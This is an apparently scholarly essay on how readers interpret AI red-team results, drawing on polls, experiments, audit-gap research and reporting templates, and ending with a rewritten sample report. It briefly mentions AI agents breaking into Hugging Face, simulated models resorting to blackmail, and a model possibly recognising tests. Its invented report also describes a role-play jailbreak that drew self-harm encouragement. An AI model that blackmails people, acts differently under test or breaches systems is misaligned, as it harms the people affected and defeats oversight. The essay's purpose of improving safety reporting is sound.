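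None of this wording implies that a tested model is safe. The EU's text links testing to mitigation, and all four laws provide for incident reports, which would make little sense if legislators expected tests to catch everything. So the laws are weak evidence that legislators don't see red teaming as a guarantee of safety.

But a law's wording is weak evidence of what legislators believe. It is a compromise among people with different views, and many who voted for it did not help draft it. A legislator could vote for mandatory adversarial testing because they think it proves safety, or because they think it is a poor test but better than none. Most readers of the companies' reports will also be enforcement officials, who may not share the legislators' assumptions.

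Voluntary agreements are also hard to interpret. In September 2026 President Trump announced that AI executives had agreed to third-party safety assessments and stricter internal controls in place of new federal rules, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). This could mean that the White House thinks highly of such assessments or, equally, that it opposes new rules regardless of what the assessments can do.

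A politician's reaction to a particular result is better evidence, though examples are rare. Senator Hassan responded to the GAO tests with more alarm than the results justified, which is the opposite of the mistake CSET describes.

### Support for testing

A large majority of Americans want AI systems tested. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) report surveys from June 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is from late September, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

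| Poll | People asked | Proposal | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,690 adults | Companies must publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems | 89% | 11% |
| Verasight | 1,690 adults | Independent review of those systems before release | 89% | 11% |
| Quinnipiac | 1,202 adults | Companies must meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% | 9% |
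| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

The difference between 89% and 71% is smaller than it looks. Verasight's figures for and against add up to 100%, while 16% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents took neither side. Of the institute's respondents who took a side, about 85% supported mandatory testing. The institute recruited from opt-in online panels, so the uncertainty in its figures is larger than the stated 4.2-point margin of error.

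People also care who does the testing. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey in which 72% of adults said independent experts should test AI systems before release. Respondents could choose more than one option, and fewer chose the government (48%) or each company (37%). Readers with this preference may be reassured by the "twelve external testers" in the invented statement about the chat model, although external testers aren't always independent.

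These polls don't show what people expect from a test. Some may support testing because they think it can prove a model is safe. Others may expect it to expose unsafe models, or may support anything that slows AI companies down. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 68% preferred a formal review "like new drugs" to a light-touch approach. Drug trials can estimate how often common side effects occur, which most red teams can't do for harmful outputs. Respondents who chose formal review might believe AI tests are just as informative, or might only want companies to need permission before a release.

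Some poll questions also include an assumption about testing. Verasight found that 80% of respondents would let the federal government block an AI system "found to pose a risk". Every system poses some risk, so respondents had to imagine their own threshold, and we can't tell from the poll where they set it.

### What people think testing achieves

An online experiment in 2026 came closer to measuring this. Researchers recruited Americans without a background in computer science or AI and asked them, among other things, to what extent testing an AI system can eliminate flaws, prevent hacking and prevent people from being harmed. Participants could choose answers from "not at all" to "to a very large extent", or "unsure". They then read seven or eight pages of articles about AI and answered a second set of questions. The researchers kept data only from the 815 participants who got at least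 seven of nine comprehension questions right.

Before the reading, the average answer was about 2.2 on a scale that started at "not at all" and ran from either 0 to 4 or 1 to 5. This is slightly above "to a moderate extent" if the scale starts at 0, but closer to "to a small extent" if it starts at 1. Answers to other questions make a scale starting at 0 more plausible. For example, participants averaged about 3.2 on a set of statements that included "AI systems are able to influence people's opinions and decisions". On a scale starting at 1, this would mean they were almost neutral, which is hard to believe.

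On either scale, the average person did not think that testing comes close to guaranteeing safety. This is some evidence that the public doesn't generally make the mistake CSET describes. But a minority could still think testing prevents nearly all harm, and they would be the people most likely to misread a clean result.

The experiment mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as "the model thinks", changes people's opinions. Such descriptions made no detectable difference to their confidence in testing. A fifth group, of 97 people, instead read about the dangers of AI: an overview of catastrophic risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report by Anthropic on simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. This group's average confidence fell from 2.17 to 1.85, about a third of the distance between neighbouring answers. The researchers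 calculated that their data were about 37 times as likely if there was a real change as if there was none.

Some of the change could come from the questions, which were different before and after the reading. The second set covered harmful uses, false statements and unexpected outcomes. The other four groups answered the same two sets, and their averages rose by 0.13 to 0.27. Compared with them, the people who read about dangers became less confident by about 0.5. But the other groups read ordinary articles about AI, which may have made them more confident. Since no group answered the questions without reading anything, we can't tell how much of the difference came from each set of articles.

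The fall may have occurred because people learned about problems that testing had not solved, or because they became gloomier about AI in general. The same group's view of AI's effect on society worsened by even more (0.40), which fits the second explanation. Anthropic found the behaviour described in the blackmail article by testing, so the article is evidence that tests can reveal serious flaws, but readers may have remembered only that the models had them. If people generally respond to news of red-team findings this way, companies that test thoroughly and publish what they find could reduce people's confidence in testing.

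The fall shows neither an improvement nor a loss of understanding, because the questions have no correct answers. Someone could reasonably say that testing prevents no harm if they think of it only as measurement, or that it prevents a lot if they include the fixes that follow. The questions were also about testing in general, and no respondent saw a red team's results. To find misconceptions, researchers would have to describe a particular test and ask what it establishes, such as whether 520 clean prompts in one category reveal anything about the others.

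### Financial audits as a comparison

Researchers have studied a similar problem in financial auditing for decades. They call it the expectation gap, the difference between what the public thinks an audit delivers and what it actually delivers. In 2019 the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) surveyed 11,000 people, and only 34% correctly identified the auditor's role.

An auditor's role is to give an opinion on whether a company's financial statements are free of material errors and fraud. Auditors offer "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not certainty, and they check samples rather than every transaction. A clean audit opinion doesn't mean the company is well run or a good investment. Someone could easily read more into it, much as the parent in the invented interview thought the testers had "tried pretty much everything".

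ACCA divides the gap into three parts, and each has a counterpart in red teaming.

| Part of the gap | In auditing | A possible example in red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | The public is wrong about what auditors do | A parent thinks the testers tried every kind of attack |
| Performance gap | Auditors don't do what the standards or regulations require | Testers skip part of the agreed test because a manager is in a hurry |
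| Evolution gap | Audits need to change to meet public demand or use new technology | People want tests of a chatbot's effect on children, but the company tests only for help with weapons |

Only the knowledge gap consists of misconceptions. A better explanation could correct the parent's belief about the attacks, but it wouldn't make testers do the work they skipped. Someone who says "they ought to check what it does to teenagers" hasn't misunderstood the exercise, so closing the evolution gap may require a different test.

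Brenda Porter's study of auditing in New Zealand, *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993), suggests that professionals would be wrong to blame the whole gap on ignorance, as they are tempted to do. Porter attributed about a third of the gap to unreasonable expectations and 16% to auditors' poor performance. The remaining half came from duties that people could reasonably expect of auditors but that the standards did not require. There is no reason to expect the same proportions for red teaming, but a company that blames its readers for expecting too much should also consider whether it did enough testing.

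Education seems to narrow the part of the gap that comes from misunderstanding. In *The Effect of Education on the Audit Expectation Gap* (1993), Gary Monroe and David Woodliff questioned Australian students at the beginning and end of a semester. By the end, those taking an auditing course assigned auditors much less responsibility, which brought them closer to auditors' own views. Marketing students' beliefs changed much less.

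This is encouraging, but the students had chosen their courses, so the study wasn't a randomised trial. They also had months of teaching, while most people will read one paragraph about a red team. The study also measured agreement with auditors, who benefit when the public expects less of them because they are then blamed less when a company collapses. A student who adopts their view may have learned either what the law requires or how to make excuses for the profession. An AI company that taught the public about the limits of red teaming would have the same conflict of interest.

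### Where the comparison with audits fails

The most important difference is that a question about an auditor's role has a correct answer, so ACCA could mark people's answers against laws and professional standards. If a survey asked what a red team does, very different answers would each be right for some exercises. Researchers can measure a knowledge gap about a particular exercise if they have its records, but they can't produce a figure like ACCA's 34% for red teaming in general. The performance gap is equally hard to measure without a standard that testers are expected to meet.

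Auditors also finish with a formal opinion, whereas red teamers may list their findings and leave the company to interpret them. A statement such as "no critical issues remain" may therefore be the company's conclusion, even if readers attribute it to the testers.

Audits and red teaming also differ in what they examine. An audit mostly covers a past year, and the accounts for that year stay the same unless the company restates them. A red team's results are useful mainly as a guide to what a system will do later, when the company may have changed it and people may attack it in new ways. Managers who commit fraud try to deceive auditors, but they can't change last year's transactions after the audit, while attackers can keep trying new prompts on a chatbot for as long as it is available.

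These differences could make the gap wider for red teaming, because readers have no fixed standard to learn, but people may also have fewer settled beliefs about it to correct. Audits have been a familiar part of business for generations, while most people have probably never read a red-team report. When Verasight asked whom people trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, the US government or Anthropic, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Many people may form a view of red teaming only when an interviewer gives them a statement about it. If so, the statement's wording probably strongly influences what they believe.

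### When distrust goes too far

People can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a sound test because they distrust the company that reports it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Verasight found that 43% thought the regulations AI companies had proposed were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public.

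Neither poll shows that people dismiss sound tests. Someone can distrust a chief executive and still accept a result from an outside laboratory, and the support for independent testing suggests that many people would. People who distrust companies can also put too much faith in testing. The parent in the invented interview thought that companies "only tell us the good bits" but still concluded from the 520 prompts that "that side of it is safe". A poll about trust would have counted this parent as a sceptic and missed the misconception.

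Readers can reasonably discount a company's clean result somewhat for self-interest, and Kaur's invented campaign can show how much. The campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so an honest report that it found nothing should lower the chance that a system is unsafe from 50% to 10%. But suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the company would announce a clean result whatever the testers found. The announcement should then lower the reader's estimate that the system is unsafe only from 50% to 48%, so the reader is right to find it almost uninformative.

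It would be a mistake to apply the same discount to every result. If an independent group ran the same campaign and published the result itself, the reader might put the chance of an automatic "all clear" at 10%. Their estimate of the chance that the system is unsafe should then fall to about 17%. A reader who stayed near 50% would be ignoring good evidence because of who made the product.

Distrust should also affect bad news differently. A company that hides failures has no obvious reason to invent them, so if it admits that the campaign broke its system, even the most suspicious reader should raise the chance that the system is unsafe from 50% to 90%. People who ignore everything a company publishes would miss its admissions of failure, which are the most believable parts.

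Researchers could test for this by giving everyone the same description of a clean result and randomly naming either the company or an independent laboratory as the source. They would ask people, before and after reading it, how likely the system is to cause harm. If people changed their minds only when the laboratory was the source, their distrust of the company would look reasonable. If people didn't change their minds in either case, the researchers would need to ask why, since those people might distrust the laboratory too or think that no test of this kind can reveal anything.

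## How reports can state what was shown

Better wording could prevent some misreadings of red-team results. Researchers have proposed several formats for reporting AI tests, but most reflect experts' opinions about what a report should contain. There is much less evidence about how readers interpret reports in these formats.

### A template for clean results

Kaur's template has 22 fields, which a company would fill in for each category of harm before relying on a clean result. The table groups these fields. Kaur doesn't sort them by reader, so the right-hand column is only a proposal, based on the mistakes the invented parent and official made.

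| Group | What the company reports | What a lay reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| The test | The kind of harm, the method of attack, and what counts as one trial | The kind of harm and the method, in plain words |
| The counts | Trials, failures, answers per prompt, and how closely related the prompts are | How many attempts, and how many failures |
| The limits | The upper bound on the failure rate, and the smallest difference the test could detect | One bound |
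| Strength of evidence | How often the testers break unsafe and acceptable systems, and the likelihood ratio | Whether the testers could find the problem in a system known to have it |
| Reach | How closely the prompts resemble real use, and results for reworded prompts and new attacks | What the test left out |
| Conclusion | The strongest claim that the numbers support | The same, in plain words |

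The conclusion matters most because the same result can support different claims. If an unsafe system would fail on 1% of prompts, a company with 520 clean prompts may claim that the result raises the odds that its system is safe by a factor of ten. If an unsafe system would fail on only 0.01%, the company may claim no more than an upper bound of one in 174 on the failure rate. Kaur thinks it should publish that bound instead of writing that it observed no harmful outputs. When a harm is too rare to detect with any practical number of prompts, the company should say that a clean result can't show whether the system is safe and name the other evidence it relies on.

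Kaur also wants companies to register their categories, target failure rates and release criteria in advance, so that they can't choose flattering ones afterwards. Kaur says companies already hold all the data the template requires. This seems too optimistic, because it is hard to measure how often testers "break" an acceptable system.

### What the numbers leave out

Kaur's template has no field for the testers' identity, the fix or the decision to release. Two other formats fill some of these gaps.

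McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and set out 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological knowledge. STREAM doesn't cover red teaming, but many of its criteria would suit a red-team report. A company should name the exact version of the model tested and the safeguards that were active, and describe what result would have overturned its conclusion. It should also state how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about what they meant.

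Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three reports published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. Seven of the criteria were not met by any of the three. For example, none gave a sample question or named a specific result that would have disproved the company's conclusions.

One of their examples shows how a missing detail can mislead. OpenAI tested its models o3 and o1 on an easier version of a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, in which the model picks one correct answer. It reported that both scored 59%, which looks like no progress. On the version that the test's makers later recommended, in which the model must find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

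Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, focus on the circumstances of a test, including who the evaluators were, who chose and paid them, and what access they had. They examined 20 reports from 2023 to 2025. Only three disclosed anything about conflicts of interest, contracts or how the organisation selected its evaluators, and seven described the evaluators' access or resources. None stated when its findings would expire. A red-team report could state this in one sentence, such as "These results no longer apply if we retrain the model or let it browse the web."

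STREAM and Audit Cards assess how fully a company reports its tests, so a company could run a poor test and still fill in every field. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may find it hard to verify what a company discloses.

### One record, two views

The experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers have little time and often read evaluation reports only at a high level. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, designed a website with such readers in mind. They reviewed 52 papers and interviewed technical and policy specialists between February and April 2026. (The paper gives the number of interviewees as 12 in some places and ten in others, but its list has 12.)

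Nearly all the technical evaluators cared about whether they could rerun a test, while all the policy specialists wanted to know who had reported a result and whether they were independent of the developer. The policy specialists also wanted clear takeaways. Reuel and colleagues sum up the policy reader's needs as accountability, the risks a test covers, and a plain explanation of the score and its limits.

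The website therefore shows the same record in two ways. The research view lists the exact settings that are missing. The summary view, which visitors see first, has sentences like "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also has three fixed notes on what the test measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

Reuel and colleagues used the system to check about 102,000 published benchmark results. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. Of the pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 94 of them.

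They also found that the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. This low figure may mostly reflect gaps in the system's own collection, since it could match only 211 of the 635 benchmarks to a stored description. Among the benchmarks used on GPT-5, those with a match scored 93%, and the rest scored 11%.

The audit covers benchmarks, so it can't show how complete red-team reports are. The interviewees generally liked the website, and one called the time it saves "huge". But the researchers found them through their own networks and interviewed no ordinary members of the public. They haven't yet systematically tested how well people can use the site. Offering two views of one record is a sensible design, but nobody has shown that it leads readers to the right conclusions.

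### Do people do better with a short version?

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence from readers. They designed a card that sets out an AI system's benefits, risks, safeguards and data, and compared it with a longer report containing the same kinds of information. The 235 participants, all US residents, were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who resembled the population in age, sex and race.

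Each person read the card for one invented system and the report for another. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a licence-plate reader for a car park. After reading each document, the person wrote an email for or against using the system. Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which format the writer had read.

| Group | Average rating with the report | With the card | Average time with the report | With the card | Preferred the card |
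|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

All three groups wrote much better emails in less time with the card. But the raters gave high marks to emails with a clear recommendation and varied arguments about risks, data, benefits and safeguards, which are also the card's main topics, so the ratings may partly measure how easily people could find points to reuse. Someone could write a highly rated email and still think that a clean test proves a system is safe.

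One developer found the card so simple that "there may be something missing in the big picture". Readers of a red-team summary would be right to suspect the same. Bogucka and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which non-experts found a short description of an AI model easier to understand than a long one, but trusted the AI slightly less.

Trust may also depend on who issues the summary. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 practitioners AI model labels that resembled the EU's energy labels. The practitioners liked the labels' simplicity, though some misunderstood parts of them, and their trust depended strongly on the issuer's credibility. One called a label "Very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". The labels covered energy use and accuracy, and all the participants had some understanding of AI, so the study is weak evidence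 about how the public would read a safety summary.

### Do caveats work?

Research on AI warnings gives little reason to think it would be enough for a company to leave its statement as it is and add "Testing cannot find every problem."

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no banner or one of three banners. The first said that the chatbot was an AI, the second warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third added a sentence to that warning about harm to relationships and well-being.

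The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. The table shows the effects of the two stronger warnings, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group without a banner.

| Outcome | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Perceived objectivity of the chatbot | −0.11* | −0.11* |
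| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The warnings made people think slightly less of the chatbot but didn't reliably change what they concluded about themselves. The paper's title is a little stronger than the data support. The researchers had chosen 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. The 95% confidence intervals for people's belief that they were in the right include reductions of up to about 0.2, so a small but useful effect is still possible.

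A caveat might work better in a red-team report, where no one is flattering the reader about a personal quarrel. Ibrahim and colleagues note that warning labels have reduced people's belief in false news. Their own result is still a good reason to measure what readers conclude as well as how much they trust the source. A general caveat could make a reader like the invented parent trust the company less without correcting the mistaken belief about the 520 prompts.

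Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, suggests that disclaimers can backfire because some people take them as a sign of honesty. In this exploratory study, 52 mostly highly educated people rated short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. On average, they rated the disclaimer's influence on them between 3.12 and 3.40 out of 5, and its placement made no significant difference.

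The lowest average, 3.12, was for texts with no disclaimer. People were reporting a moderate influence from something they hadn't seen, so the question can't have measured influence well. The idea that disclaimers increase trust is plausible, but it is based on some participants' written comments, and this study doesn't establish it.

Specific caveats seem more promising than general ones. "We tested only in English" identifies a conclusion the reader should not draw, while "testing has limits" applies equally to a good test and a bad one. Neither experiment compared these two kinds of caveat.

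### What readers make of "low risk"

Climate scientists have faced a similar problem with words for probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assigns numerical ranges to phrases such as "very likely". In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked people to put numbers on the phrases in the panel's sentences. People disagreed widely, and their numbers tended to be closer to 50% than the panel intended. They did better when the range appeared beside the phrase.

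"Low risk" is harder to interpret than "very likely" because it combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A company that has measured a rate should report it next to the rating. Anthropic has no measured rate behind its "low" rating for catastrophic misalignment, and inventing one would be worse than giving none. It could instead describe what evidence would raise or lower the rating, much as STREAM asks companies to describe what would overturn their conclusions.

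The form of a number also affects how well readers understand it. Bogucka and colleagues cite research showing that people who are less comfortable with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%". Readers also need to know what the number refers to. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) gives the example of an "11% hallucination rate", which leaves readers to guess 11% of what, for whom and under which conditions.

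### The example report, rewritten

The invented statement about twelve testers and 520 prompts leaves out most of what a reader needs, so rewriting it requires inventing more facts. This version is for technical readers.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | Version 2.1 of the chat model, with its usual filters. No web browsing or images. |
| Testers | Twelve external testers, 240 hours in total, 2–13 March. The company chose and paid them. |
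| Scope | In English: (A) requests for help with making weapons, and (B) conversations that might encourage self-harm. |
| Exclusions | Other harms and languages, users under 18, and effects that build up over months. |
| Result A | 520 single prompts from a fixed list, in 52 families of ten, with one answer each. Two people scored every answer and found none harmful. The 95% upper bound is 0.57% if the prompts are independent, 0.82% if the correlation within families is 0.1, and 5.6% if it is 1. |
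| Control for A | The same prompts drew 31 harmful answers from an older version with a known weakness. |
| Result B | Testers improvised. One attack, a role-play over several messages, worked in 7 of 20 repeats. |
| Fix | Version 2.2 adds a filter that reads whole conversations. Three testers tried 60 new variants of the attack, and none worked (upper bound 4.9% if independent). The company repeated test A with the same result. |
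| Remaining uncertainty | Improvised testing gives no overall failure rate for B. The model may have recognised the tests. Test A could easily miss failures rarer than one in 1,000. |
| Disagreement | Two of the twelve testers wanted a longer retest. |
| Decision | The company's safety committee released version 2.2 to adults on 2 April. It knows of no unfixed problem that could help someone cause death or serious injury. |
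| Expiry | These results no longer apply if the company retrains the model or adds tools. |

The three bounds in result A show how much the bound depends on whether the prompts are really different. The highest results from counting each family as a single prompt. The middle one comes from a beta-binomial model, the kind of method Kaur recommends for related prompts.

This version is for general readers and uses the same facts:

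> We paid twelve outside testers to spend about 20 hours each trying to make our chatbot give dangerous answers in English. The chatbot gave no harmful answers to 520 requests for help with making weapons, but the true rate of harmful answers to requests like these could be anywhere from zero to about 8 in every 1,000. We don't know the rate for other kinds of request. The testers also found a way to make the chatbot encourage self-harm. We added a filter, and testers then tried 60 versions of the same trick. None worked, but there may be other tricks that do. We did not test other languages, pictures, or what happens when children and teenagers use the chatbot. We have released it for adults only, and we will test it again before we let it browse the web.

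The general version is about four times as long as the original but can still be read in a minute. It gives only the middle bound and omits the 95% confidence level, so it should link to the technical version.

The parent could no longer reasonably think that the testers tried "pretty much everything", and the official would know that someone attacked the system again after the fix. With either version, the parent would still suspect that companies publish only the good results. To remove that suspicion, an independent organisation would have to confirm that the company had left out nothing important.

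Both versions omit "No critical issues remain." The technical version replaces it with a statement about what the company knows, and defines the kind of problem that statement covers.

### Testing the new wording

The rewritten versions are based on the evidence on formats and the mistakes in the invented interviews. Real readers might still misunderstand them in new ways, for example by taking "8 in every 1,000" as the actual failure rate. Researchers could ask members of the public to mark each of these statements as true, false or impossible to tell from what they have read.

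| Statement | Right answer, original wording | Right answer, new wording |
|---|---|---|
| The 520 safe answers prove that the chatbot always handles such requests safely. | False | False |
| The chatbot may have serious problems that nobody has found. | True | True |
| About 8 in every 1,000 such requests get a harmful answer. | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Somebody tried the attack again after the fix. | Can't tell | True |
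| The testers checked how the chatbot affects teenagers. | Can't tell | False |

The first three statements have the same right answer for both texts, so they allow a fair comparison. The last two check whether people noticed facts that only the new version contains. Researchers shouldn't add these two to the main score, because that would favour the new version. Boase and colleagues found this weakness in earlier studies of risk communication.

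A simple trial would randomly assign people to read the original statement, the original with "Testing cannot find every problem" added, or the new general version. The main outcome would be the share who wrongly accept the first statement in the table. If half the readers of the original make this mistake, a trial with about 390 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%. The trial would need about 1,170 people in total, fewer than half as many as Ibrahim and colleagues had.

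The trial should also check whether the new wording merely makes everyone more suspicious. Half of each group could read about a test with 20 prompts instead of 520, with the upper bound changed to match (about 140 in every 1,000, if the prompts are independent). Readers who understand the result should be more reassured by the larger test. If the new wording makes people equally doubtful about both tests, it has lowered their confidence without improving their understanding. The trial would need more people to detect whether the wordings differ in how well they help readers tell the two tests apart.

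Researchers could then ask people whether they would let a 13-year-old use the chatbot and how much they trust the company. These questions have no right answers, but the responses would show whether the wording affects decisions or only opinions of the company, the gap Ibrahim and colleagues found. Interviews would suit officials and developers better, because it would be hard to recruit 1,170 of them.

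### Attackers, overload and liability

Most of the rewritten report consists of counts, dates and conditions, which are little use to an attacker. The prompts that worked could help attackers, so companies have a good reason to withhold them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishing a statement from that body. Reed and colleagues add that a company can usually redact an example and still show readers what kind of test it was.

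The list of exclusions is harder to defend on these grounds, because a statement like "We tested only in English" could encourage attackers to try other languages. They would probably try them anyway. But if a gap is both dangerous and hard to guess, the company should close it before publishing or have the independent body describe it in general terms.

Detail can also overload readers. Kaur's 22 fields would produce 220 entries for a company that tests ten categories of harm, and Schwartz and Waters cite research showing that technical results with little context can make decisions harder. Bogucka and colleagues' results support giving most people the short version, but specialists still need the long version to check the short one. Writing both takes time that testers may not have, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge. However, the company should already have most of the facts in its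 records.

The third worry is that publishing failures will lead to bad publicity or lawsuits. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), guidance from an industry group, warns that focusing on the number of failures may discourage companies from testing thoroughly and sharing the results. It gives the example of 500 harmful outputs, which is a rate of 50% in 1,000 attempts but 0.005% in 10 million. Technology companies have an obvious interest in this argument, but it is correct, and it is also a reason to publish the number of attempts.

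The Tech Coalition explains that companies often can't lawfully generate child sexual abuse material, even to test their safeguards, so they may test related but legal content instead. A report should state this, because a reader who sees "child safety: no failures" may assume that the testers tried to generate the illegal material.

A detailed report could make a company more likely to lose a lawsuit, depending on the country and the facts. A record of known failures could help someone who sues over one of them. But a vague reassurance carries legal risk too, for example under California's rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that publishes its exclusions and upper bounds should find it easier to show good faith than one that wrote only "No critical issues remain."
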